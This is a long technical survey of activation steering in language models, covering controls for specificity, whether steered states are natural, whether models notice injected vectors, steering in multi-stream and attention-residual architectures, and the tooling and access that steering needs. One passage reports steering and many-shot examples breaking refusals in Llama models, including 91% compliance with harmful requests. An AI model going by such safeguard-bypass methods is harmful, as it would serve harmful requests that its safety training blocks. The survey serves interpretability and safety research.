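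The depth of the intervention may explain part of this. The heads that supply the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the vectors go in after blocks 7 and 8. The model hasn't yet run the heads that write the task information to the last token, so there may be little for a transplant to restore. The natural change could be much larger a few layers after those heads. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that a task state might arise later or at other positions. Their one-block transplant leaves those other positions as they were in the shuffled prompt.

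In Llama, only the right function vector helped, while in Qwen three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well. This difference may not come from the models, since the task, layer and strength also differed. Shih and colleagues tested each model on one task at one layer, and chose both because steering worked well there.

They also tested whether the model quickly turns the vector into a task state of its own. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it later, which removes its direct path but keeps whatever the blocks in between wrote in response. For all fourteen vectors tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and 18–25 of 32 in Llama. By those depths, comparison directions also had effects. So for most of the network, the blocks' response did not produce the task-specific effect without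 the vector itself.

In a further test, Shih and colleagues used the prompt to assign the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not switch with it. Part of the effect stayed attached to the same literal label, so the vector also did not act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

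### Testing whether an effect is specific

Raj compared steering vectors with three controls at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. The simplest control is a random vector of equal length. The second is built from the same examples as the real vector, but with their labels shuffled. The third is a random vector adjusted until it changes the output on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the real vector. This control is the strictest, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The real vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all the controls had effects near zero.

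A vector for explaining things by analogy also passes strong tests. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding it to Gemma-2-9B-IT raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53, while random vectors of the same length left the model's overall score unchanged. Subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. These experiments rule out mere disruption as the cause, but they don't test whether any later step uses the vector as the model's own plan to write an analogy.

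Random vectors change some behaviours more easily than others. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that, with ordinary steering at a fixed strength, random directions brought modest gains on three tasks, including a jailbreak benchmark, but not on the others. The result of a random-vector control on one behaviour is therefore little evidence about another.

### Different vectors with similar effects

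A vector that outperforms every control may not be the only one that works. To first order, adding αv changes the logits by αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the state. If Jv₀ = 0 for a nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. For example, if no later component uses the third entry of the state, adding (1, 0, 0) has the same effect on the logits as adding (1, 0, 5).

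*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to prove that behaviour alone cannot single out one steering vector. The proof holds only for small α and only if such a v₀ exists. J varies between prompts, so v₀ would have to satisfy the condition for all of them. J also has one row per vocabulary token, usually far more rows than the state has dimensions, so an exact v₀ need not exist.

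The experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and used classifiers to score the text. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector v changed the scores by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors built by two different methods also produced similar scores, even when they pointed in quite different directions.

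Adding an extra vector as long as v, however, moved the logits 54% to 84% as much as v itself did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as support, because the logits for v and for an unrelated random vector were further apart. But geometry alone predicts that, since two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either one is long. The ratio of the movement from the extra vector to the distance between the logits for v and the random vector would then be about 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

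The estimate of how many directions have no effect is also doubtful, because it counts the directions in which states from 200 prompts hardly vary. A model may still respond strongly to a vector added in one of those directions.

The experiments show that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that their effects are indistinguishable. Similar scores are still enough to show that we can't infer "v is the model's politeness direction" from "v produces politeness". This is consistent with Braun's findings for vectors from different styles of prompt.

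### Whether a prompt could produce the steered state

By a stricter standard, a steered state is natural only if some text could put the model in it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no text could. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so its reachable states are isolated points in a continuous space. Moving one of these points by v would land exactly on another only by coincidence. The proof covers mean-difference vectors, even though they are computed from the same model's activations. If someone picks v to force a match at one position, the states at the next position almost surely differ.

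This result is less informative than it sounds, because it applies equally to an added vector a millionth as long as the state and so cannot distinguish a natural-sized edit from one 77 times too large. Presumably no prompt exactly produces the state created by Shih and colleagues' edit of the hidden bit either, yet the model still computes from it correctly. The practical question is whether some prompt comes close to the edited state, which Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. Their proof also does not account for rounding in real hardware, although they saw the same pattern in a model with heavily rounded weights.

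In three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the researchers tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find one that would reproduce a given state. The search recovered the prompt from ordinary states but failed at the first token for steered ones. The tokens that came closest to reproducing the steered states mostly spelled out the original prompt, which led to the unsteered answer.

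They also placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its internal states were further from the steered states than they were with no examples. Similar behaviour thus came from different internal states. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, examples and steering contribute to the same sum of log-odds. That sum may describe the output well even if the two work differently inside the model.

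In safety testing, a steering attack therefore doesn't show what users can do with text. An adversarially trained version of Llama 3 8B complied with none of 572 harmful requests when its answer had to begin with "Here", but with 91% of them under steering. The ordinary version complied with more than 90% in both cases.

### The right answer by the wrong route

If an intervention moves the residual stream into an unnatural state, it may trigger computation that never occurs on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common methods, including adding mean differences, move states away from their natural distribution even when they produce the intended behaviour. This can be harmless if the deviation doesn't affect what later layers compute.

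In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test with a known correct answer by planting extra pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can switch on when an intervention pushes later layers outside their usual range. Turning the pathways off shows whether an intervention succeeded because of them.

One test for these false successes is to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappears. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this test identified them better than the distance from the edited state to the nearest natural state, which did worse than chance. The test reliably exposed pathways that made single neurons unusually active, but often missed pathways where only the combination of activities was unusual.

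Directions trained to change the answer were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes depended mainly on the more visible kind of planted pathway. Vectors trained by gradient descent are therefore less reliable evidence about a model's mechanism than their performance suggests.

Liu and Chen found almost no such cases in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a verb-agreement task looked suspicious, but only for trained directions that were excluded from the part of the state known to matter. The problem does occur but may be uncommon with simpler interventions, though their check can't detect every hidden pathway.

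### Following the curve of natural states

Experiments that change how steering moves the state suggest a closer link between steering and the model's own computation. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 states for each answer and found that the seven averages lie around a loop in the order of the week.

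A straight line between two points on a loop leaves the loop. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is the centre, which is equally far from every day. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's state with points along such lines and along a curve fitted through the averages. Probability passed smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but on the straight lines it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes the most likely.

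Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve stayed about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along a straight line. The researchers also tested the reverse, searching for states that would make the output pass naturally from one day to another. The path they found followed the curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). The search was limited to 32 directions in which natural states vary a lot, so it could not have found a wholly unnatural path.

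In these experiments, a natural state at a single layer was enough to change the answer, unlike in Shih and colleagues' transplant. Depth is a likely reason, because the model has nearly finished working out the answer by layer 28 of 32. The result therefore shows that later layers respond sensibly to natural states, but not that the model would use the new day in further calculation. Testing that would require a question with a second step, such as asking for the day after the answer.

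### Whether models notice an added vector

Researchers who use a vector as a neutral probe assume that the model responds to the concept the vector represents and not to the intervention itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models by adding concept vectors and asking whether the model detected an "injected thought". The models sometimes reported one and named the concept before the vector had influenced any text they could have read back. In 100 trials without a vector, production models never reported an injected thought.

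A "yes" may mean little, because Hahami and colleagues found a general shift toward "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested eight layers and five strengths in Llama-3.1-8B and found that this shift explained the whole effect.

A single "yes" direction does not seem to explain the results in larger models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported added vectors at modest rates, with no false alarms. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the vectors A − B and B − A could trigger it, but both did for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. The model lacked this ability before fine-tuning, when it reported detecting something about 40% of the time whether or not a vector was added. Removing the refusal direction from the fine-tuned model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, so training to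 refuse may suppress such reports.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector at one of ten positions, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none" instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess among the positions. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. When they redirected the attention of one or two heads to another position, the model often reported that position instead.

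It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that they are better at detecting that something was added than at identifying it. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), earlier work also found that models cannot reliably distinguish a changed internal state from a manipulated prompt, which suggests that they may just be detecting something odd. Even that is a problem for anyone who wants to use the added vector as a neutral probe.

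Training makes detection of added vectors much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, seven models rarely reported these vectors at first, but after fine-tuning the best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. The fine-tuned models missed vectors that pointed in unfamiliar directions, so they had learned to recognise a certain family of vectors rather than interference in general.

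Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Vectors for wrong answers succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in the fine-tuned models than in the originals, perhaps partly because fine-tuning itself weakened the models. Llama-3.3-70B can resist without such training, by breaking off a steered answer and starting again. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* traces part of this resistance to 26 autoencoder features. Switching them off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

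Zou and colleagues' models could not locate random vectors, and a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B in *Steering Awareness* correctly rejected 94% of them. The usual specificity control, a random vector of equal length, therefore doesn't control for the model reacting to being steered. A vector for an unrelated concept, added at the same strength, is a better comparison because the model is about as likely to detect it as the vector being tested.

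## Models in which layers do not share one running sum

In the standard design, the hidden state both stores everything earlier layers have written and is the vector that the next layer reads. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, treat writing and reading as separate operations and note that the standard read simply returns the stored vector. In DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two families of large open-weight models from 2026, what is stored differs from what the next layer reads. "Add v at layer ℓ" can then mean several interventions with different direct paths.

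### Why designers changed the sum

As the standard sum grows with depth, each write makes up less of it. Each of 100 equally long writes would be a tenth as long as their sum if they were all at right angles to each other, and a hundredth as long if they all pointed the same way. Later layers therefore have to write longer vectors to have the same influence.

*Attention Residuals* (2026), a report by the team behind the Kimi models, raises two further objections. Attention and MLP steps have to read the same kind of mixture, though they might work better with different ones. Later layers also can't separate two outputs once the model has added them together.

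Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, are meant to increase the stream's capacity. They keep n parallel streams of width d, but each attention or MLP step still works on a single vector of d numbers. This avoids enlarging every weight matrix, which increasing d would require.

### Parallel streams in DeepSeek-V4

The state at one position is now a table X with n rows, one per stream. Each attention or MLP step updates it by

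X′ = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

H_pre holds n weights that merge the streams into one vector. F is the step, including its normalisation. H_post holds n weights that set how much of the output each stream receives. The n × n matrix H_res mixes the old streams. According to *go-mHC* (2026), the state starts as n copies of the embedding, and with one stream and all weights equal to 1, the rule is the ordinary residual connection.

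The original version put no limits on H_res, and a product of many such matrices can greatly amplify the state. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured amplification by a factor of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss jumped partway through training. Their manifold-constrained version (mHC) requires the entries of H_res to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. A product of such matrices has the same properties. The constrained model trained stably, and its final loss was 0.021 lower than that of a model with ordinary residual connections.

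*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts this rule, with read weights between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2. According to Raschka, both models in the series have four streams, each with 7,168 numbers in V4-Pro and 4,096 in V4-Flash. A hidden state in V4-Flash therefore has 16,384 numbers per token.

### The direct path through parallel streams

A vector v added to every stream stays unchanged in each of them along the direct path, however many layers follow. The entries of H_res are non-negative and each row sums to one, so mixing replaces each stream with a weighted average of the old streams. Each old stream contains an extra v, so each average does too.

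If someone adds v only to stream j, stream i receives H_ij v, where H_ij is the entry of H_res in row i and column j. The vector spreads, but the pieces still sum to v because column j sums to one. With two streams and

H_res = [ 0.75 0.25 ; 0.25 0.75 ]

a vector added to the first stream becomes 0.75v and 0.25v after one step, then 0.625v and 0.375v after two.

The same argument shows that the standard design survives in one respect. Let s be the total of the streams and c the sum of the write weights. Adding up the rows of the update gives

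s′ = s + c F(H_pre X)

so the total is still a running sum, except that c varies with the state. No attention or MLP step reads this total, though. Each reads a weighted mixture, in which a vector present in every stream appears multiplied by the sum of the read weights. The output layer doesn't read the plain total either. *HyperDFlash* (2026), which is about generating text faster with DeepSeek-V4, describes a gated merge of the streams at the end. The conserved total therefore does not fix the effect on the logits.

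The model computes all three sets of weights from the current state, so an added vector changes them too. Let Δ be the table of added vectors, and H and H* the mixing matrices without and with the addition. The mixed streams then change by

H*(X + Δ) − HX = HΔ + (H* − H)(X + Δ)

The first term is the direct path, and the second is a response to the changed weights. Since the columns of H and H* both sum to one, the second term adds up to zero over the streams, so it can move content between streams but can't change the total. The rows also sum to one, so if Δ is v in every stream, the change in mixing doesn't affect v. The read and write weights are not constrained this way, so changing them can affect the total through F.

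Real models meet the constraint only approximately. The algorithm starts with a matrix of positive entries and runs 20 rounds. In each round, it divides every column by its sum, then every row by its sum. One round on the matrix [ 2 1 ; 1 1 ] gives [ 0.571 0.429 ; 0.4 0.6 ]. The rows of the result sum to one, but the columns sum to 0.971 and 1.029.

Because the rows are normalized last, a vector added to every stream keeps its size, apart from rounding error. If a vector v is added to only one stream, its total across all streams can drift. Xie and colleagues found a maximum gain of about 1.6 over many layers, so the total could grow to about 1.6v. The same vector added to some other stream would then have to shrink, because the row sums fix the sum of all the matrix entries.

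### Which streams a trained model uses

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, recorded these weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and so 86 attention and MLP steps. A typical step effectively used about two of the four streams. With the streams numbered from 0, streams 0 and 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 steps in layers 0–21, and streams 2 and 3 had the largest at 36 of the 42 steps in layers 22–42.

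Most of the mixing happened in the early layers. Replacing H_res with the identity matrix, so that each stream continued on its own, raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 1.9% when done in layers 22–42 and by 41% when done in layers 0–21. A vector added to stream 0 at layer 25 should therefore mostly stay in that stream, where later steps read little of it. The same vector added to stream 2 should have more effect. Nobody seems to have tested this.

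Fixing each early mixing matrix at its average over ordinary text raised perplexity by only 0.2%. This suggests one can often treat H_res as constant when estimating the effect of a small addition, though a strongly steered state may be further from the average than any state that ordinary text produces.

After the first layer, the streams also hold different vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.40, so contrasting prompts give four mean differences per layer, one for each stream. Adding the same vector v to all four streams is convenient because its direct path is simple, but it usually doesn't resemble the natural activation change.

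### Ablate and Rescue

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether one stream can stand in for another. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters and first ran it normally, storing the streams and all the mixing weights. Then they held those weights fixed, set two streams to zero at one layer, and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated

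recovery = 1 − KL(one restored) / KL(both zero)

The table gives the average recovery over layers for three of the six pairs.

| Streams set to zero | First stream restored | Second stream restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |

Over all pairs, recovery ranged from 58.47% to 84.40%. Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, since either can make up for much of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 also hold similar representations by a standard measure, yet restoring stream 3 recovers almost 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. Adding a vector to one of two similar streams may therefore not have the same effect as adding it to the other.

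The claim of redundancy is less well supported than the claim of asymmetry. For small shifts in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so if two streams each supply half of the same shift, restoring one removes about 75% of the divergence even though neither stream duplicates the other. Setting a stream to zero is also a drastic change, and holding the mixing weights fixed excludes part of the model's normal response. The model was weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

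A stream's importance may also vary with the text. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) removed streams on several language tasks and found that their roles depended on the prompt. It found little evidence that one stream was dominant.

### A successor with fewer routes between tokens

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces a "Single-Pass" form of mHC that changes how the streams mix, so results for V4-Flash may not apply exactly to V4.1-Flash.

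A second change limits what an added vector can affect and where it can be added. The model has 40 layers, and the upper 20 take the keys and values for their long-range attention from the state after layer 20. A vector added at layer 25 therefore can't alter those keys and values. Until it changes the generated text, it can affect later tokens only through the upper layers' local attention, which covers a short window. Most prompt tokens also skip the full upper half of the network, so they may have no state at layer 25 to add a vector to.

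### Attention over earlier outputs in Kimi K3

Attention Residuals drop the running sum altogether. The model stores the embedding o_0 and the output o_i of every attention or MLP step separately. Step t then reads

h_t = w_(t,0) o_0 + … + w_(t,t−1) o_(t−1)

where the weights are a softmax over the scores q_t · N(o_i). The query q_t is a learned vector that belongs to the reader and is the same for every token. The scores still depend on the text because the outputs do. The weights sum to one, so h_t is an average and doesn't grow merely because more outputs have accumulated. A final read of the same kind supplies the state for the output layer.

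In this design, a vector δ added to the input h_t of step t does not pass directly to later steps, because only step t reads h_t and the model does not store it. δ can affect later steps only by changing step t's output, either at the same token or, if step t is an attention step, at later tokens too.

Suppose step t reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 1 + max(0, h₁ − 1)), like block 2 in the toy model. Adding (0.5, 0) to its input leaves its output at (1, 1), so the addition has no effect, whereas in the standard design the extra 0.5 would still raise the logit of "yes". Adding (5, 0) changes the output to (1, 5), so the only effect of adding a vector that points toward "yes" is to push the output toward "no".

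Adding δ to a stored output o_i is different, because every later step can read it. If w and w* are a reader's weights without and with the addition, its input changes by

w*_i δ + Σ_j (w*_j − w_j) o_j

The first term is a direct path with its own weight for each reader. The second arises because changing o_i also changes its score, and therefore the weights of all the other outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) splits the gradient into the same two parts, a direct one and "routing feedback".

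For example, suppose the stored outputs are o_0 = (1, 0) and o_1 = (0, 1), and we add (2, 0) to o_1. The results below are for two readers with different queries, where the scores use RMSNorm with all its factors equal to 1.

| Query | Weight on o_1, before and after | Input before | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.196, 0.463 | (0.804, 0.196) | (1.463, 0.463) |
| (0, 1) | 0.804, 0.653 | (0.196, 0.804) | (1.653, 0.653) |

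The second entry of the added vector is zero, yet adding the vector raises the second entry of one reader's input and lowers the second entry of the other's. In the standard design, it would change both inputs by (2, 0).

The two kinds of addition also differ at very large strengths. If v is added to a stored output, that output's score stays bounded, so its weight in the final read can't shrink to zero. As the strength grows, the last state points ever more closely along v, and the model's output loses its dependence on the prompt, as in the standard design. If v is added to one step's input, normalisation bounds what that step can write, and the other stored outputs still reflect the prompt.

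To imitate a standard addition after layer ℓ, one would have to add v to the input of every later step and to the final read, so that each receives v with weight one.

### Groups of layers

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so the block version groups consecutive layers into blocks and sums the outputs within each block. Each step reads a weighted mixture of the embedding, the sums of finished blocks and the partial sum of its own block.

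Kimi (2026) built Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Attention Residuals. According to Su, the model has 93 layers in 8 groups, so each read draws on at most 9 sources, including the embedding. It uses 186 queries to select among these sources.

Within a group, the partial sum is an ordinary running sum. A vector added to it keeps weight one and carries into the finished group's sum, but each reader multiplies it by that reader's own weight. In the pseudocode in *Attention Residuals*, each layer passes on this partial sum, while the mixture that the next step reads is a separate, temporary variable. Adding v to "the layer's output" would therefore have a different effect from adding it to "the next step's input", although in the standard design both could edit the same vector.

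The learned weights roughly indicate how long a vector added to a stored output would directly affect later steps. In a 16-layer model, most steps gave the largest weight to the output just before them, but the embedding kept some weight throughout, and a few steps drew on much earlier outputs. The added vector's direct effect would therefore usually be strongest at the next step and occasionally reappear later.

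Reweighting probably matters too. The model's loss was 1.737 with text-dependent weights and 1.749 when it was retrained with fixed learned weights, compared with 1.766 for the standard design. About two fifths of the improvement therefore depended on the weights changing with the text.

Some vectors may cause less reweighting than others. Su merged the normalisation's learned factors into K3's queries and found that 45.5% of the resulting entries were exactly zero in the released model's arithmetic. If an added vector is nonzero only in entries where a reader's query is zero, it can change that reader's scores only by changing the length of the stored output, which normalisation divides by. The zeros may be in different entries for different readers.

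### What experiments have tested

The direct paths in both designs follow from the published equations. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled test of an added vector in a model that uses either design. Goedecke discusses steering DeepSeek-V4-Flash in an informal blog post. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) uses learned weights to spread a steering vector over many layers, but it does not change how the model itself combines outputs, so it does not test a model like K3.

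The experiments on parallel streams removed streams or replaced mixing weights. They suggest that streams differ in function, but they didn't test the effect of adding a vector.

| Design and place of the addition | What "add v at layer ℓ" must specify | Direct path | Evidence on added vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, hidden state | before attention, between attention and MLP, or after the MLP | v, with weight one | derivation and many experiments |
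| DeepSeek-V4, all streams | the size of v in each stream, and whether to add it before or after mixing | v in every stream, if all receive the same v | derivation only |
| DeepSeek-V4, one stream | which stream, and whether to add v before or after mixing | spreads over the streams, with a total of about v | derivation only |
| Kimi K3, one step's input | which attention or MLP step | none | derivation only |
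| Kimi K3, stored sum | the embedding, a finished group or the current partial sum, and the first step that reads the change | v times each later reader's weight | derivation only |

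## What access to the model an added vector requires

Anyone with enough hardware could run the missing experiments on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, because their developers released the weights. With a closed model, most people can only send and receive text. Several kinds of access lie between these two.

| Access | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Text | send a prompt and sample a reply |
| Log-probabilities | see the logarithms of the next-token probabilities |
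| Logit bias | add a chosen number to the logit of a chosen token |
| Read | record hidden states during a run |
| Write | change hidden states during a run |
| Gradients | compute how fast an output changes with each entry of a hidden state or weight |
| Weights | store, copy and edit the model's parameters |

Access to a model's weights makes every other kind of access possible, but the other kinds do not always include one another. A service can return hidden states without letting users change them, and a provider could let customers turn on a ready-made vector without showing them any hidden states.

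The usual terms, black-box, grey-box and white-box, are too vague here. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as logs, prompts and records of tool use, without the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for limited access to internals, including log-probabilities and hidden activations. A contract that promises an auditor "grey-box access" may therefore provide the activations needed to compute a steering vector, or only logs.

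The next table gives the least access that each step of a steering experiment needs.

| Step | Least access |
|---|---|
| Build v from contrasting prompts | read, at the chosen layer |
| Train v by gradient descent | write, plus gradients with respect to v |
| Add v to a hidden state | write |
| Add δ after the final normalisation | logit bias on every token |
| Make the addition permanent | weights |
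| Measure a change in behaviour | text |
| Measure the KL divergence | log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Measure the downstream response R(α) | read, at the last layer |

Making the addition permanent means changing one block's bias, which has the same effect as adding v at every position.

Someone with write access to the hidden state and access to log-probabilities can estimate the gradient without backpropagation. They add a tiny amount to one entry of the hidden state, record how much the log-probability of the target text changes, and repeat this for every entry. With a state of 4,096 numbers, this takes 4,097 runs per prompt, including one without any change. With gradient access, one forward and one backward pass give the same information.

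### What a logit bias can reproduce

If someone adds δ to the last state after the final normalisation, the logits become

W_U (N(h) + δ) = W_U N(h) + W_U δ

The second term is the same for every prompt, so a fixed logit bias b = W_U δ has the same effect. In the toy model, δ = (2, 0) corresponds to b = (2, 0, 0), which raises the logit of "yes" by 2. In this one case, a user can reproduce the effect of an added vector without changing a hidden state.

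The user still has to know the bias b, and calculating it requires the unembedding matrix. b usually has a nonzero entry for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2 small), so a service that accepts biases for only some tokens allows only an approximation of b.

Conversely, most biases do not correspond to any δ, because δ has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. The toy model is too small to show this limit. There, raising "maybe" by 1 has the same effect as lowering "yes" and "no" by 1 each, which δ = (−1, −1) does.

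The equivalence fails even if the addition comes just before the final normalisation. The table shows how adding (2, 0) and then applying RMSNorm changes two last states in the toy model.

| Last state | Normalised, without the addition | Normalised, with the addition | Bias that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.632, 1.265) | (1.177, 0.784) | (0.544, −0.480, 0) |
| (3, 2) | (1.177, 0.784) | (1.313, 0.525) | (0.136, −0.259, 0) |

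The same vector raises the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by 1.025 in the first row and by 0.396 in the second. A fixed bias could not reproduce this because it would change the log-odds by the same amount in both rows.

When a vector is added at an earlier layer, how later layers respond to it also varies with the prompt. A fixed bias therefore could not reproduce the effect of Bigelow and colleagues' persona vectors, which pushed the model towards "Yes" on some statements and "No" on others.

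A separate bias for each context could match any steered distribution. It would have to be

b_i = log p_i(steered) − log p_i(unsteered)

for every token i. But calculating it requires the steered probabilities, so someone has to run the steered model first.

Someone with only text access can sometimes get close to the effect of an added vector. In Qwen, adding "To" to the end of the prompt reproduced most of the effect of Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector.

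### Hooks and research libraries

Researchers usually add vectors through hooks in PyTorch, the software library used for most language-model research. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen part of the network has run. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of that part's output. To add αv after block ℓ, a researcher attaches a hook that returns the block's output plus αv. Hooks can also record a part's output without changing it, and Choi and Weber used them this way to record the states after all 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

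A hook stays attached until someone removes it. A researcher who forgets to remove it will also steer every later run, including those meant to be the unsteered baseline.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A hook sets three neurons in one MLP to 10, and the model's next word changes from "truth" to something like "lie". The three neurons feed the MLP's output matrix, so the edit adds a weighted sum of three of that matrix's columns to the residual stream.

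Several libraries, including TransformerLens, save researchers from writing hooks by hand. With pyvene, the researcher describes the site and type of intervention in a configuration. NNsight, built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, lets people write an intervention as if the model's internal values were ordinary program variables.

NNsight turns those lines into an "intervention graph" instead of running them immediately. In this graph, "getters" take values out of the model's computation and "setters" put values back in, so the user has both read and write access. A setter must not affect any value used to calculate what it writes. A user can therefore calculate a vector for block 20 from the state after block 5 in the same run, but using block 20's state to change block 5 takes a second run.

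The graph is separate from the model, so the researcher can send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open models loaded, runs the graphs that users submit, and sends back the values they asked to save. Somebody has to hold the weights, but NDIF's users can read and write hidden states without storing them. This qualifies Jalal-Kamali's statement that probing and steering "require weight access", which was his reason for limiting his experiments on internals to open models.

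NDIF was created partly because interpretability research had fallen behind the most capable open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, although much better open models were available. They attribute this partly to engineering difficulties. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run, so it has to be spread over many chips.

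### Adding vectors in an inference engine

Inference engines such as vLLM serve a model to many users at high speed. Much of that speed comes from techniques that make hidden states harder to reach. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that vLLM has been able to record these states by itself since version 0.18.0, but only for the tokens of the prompt. This feature, which can read the states but not change them, runs as if a second, smaller model needed them as input and saves what that model would have received.

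Plug-ins provide the write access needed to add a vector. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in whose configuration file lists the layers, the strength and the location of the vector. Each request can override these settings. An ordinary hook would not work in vLLM's fast mode, because the engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it without returning to the Python code that contains the hook. The plug-in therefore includes the vector addition in the recorded sequence.

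Batching creates another difficulty because an engine runs the tokens of several users' requests through the network together. If one request has five tokens and another has seven, each block receives a table of twelve states, and a hook that adds v to the whole table steers both requests. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, looks up where each request starts and ends and edits only the rows of requests that specify steering, so one batch can contain both steered and unsteered requests. According to its package page, Alan Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, each request can specify its own vector, layers, strength and token positions.

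Stored keys and values are a less obvious source of error. When two requests begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse the keys and values it stored for the first. According to vLLM's *Prefix caching*, it checks for a match using the tokens and extra identifiers, such as those of a LoRA adaptation or an image. The document's examples don't include an added vector. Unless the plug-in handles this itself, a request that should be unsteered could therefore reuse keys and values from an earlier prompt to which a vector was added.

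Reusing stored prompt values could also hide a vector's effect in a test of several strengths. Suppose a researcher runs a long prompt with α = 0 and then with α = 1, 2 and 4. If the engine reuses the stored prompt from the first run, it skips most of the positions where the vector should be added, and the vector seems to have almost no effect. The researcher can prevent this by turning off the reuse or giving every vector and strength its own identifier. vLLM already supports "cache salts", which keep different users' stored values separate. Reusing the prompt doesn't cause this problem when the vector is added only to the generated tokens.

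Large models are also spread over several chips. Under tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of a block's output. The chips then add up their parts, and each gets a copy of the total. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes hidden states in this setting as split across the chips. According to *vLLM-Lens*, however, the residual stream is identical on all the chips after they add up their parts, so it can be read from any one of them. The chips divide up the attention heads and MLP neurons.

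Every chip has to add the vector to its own copy of the residual stream, or the copies will differ. The chips also have to add it after their partial outputs are summed. If four chips each add v before the sum, the residual stream receives 4v.

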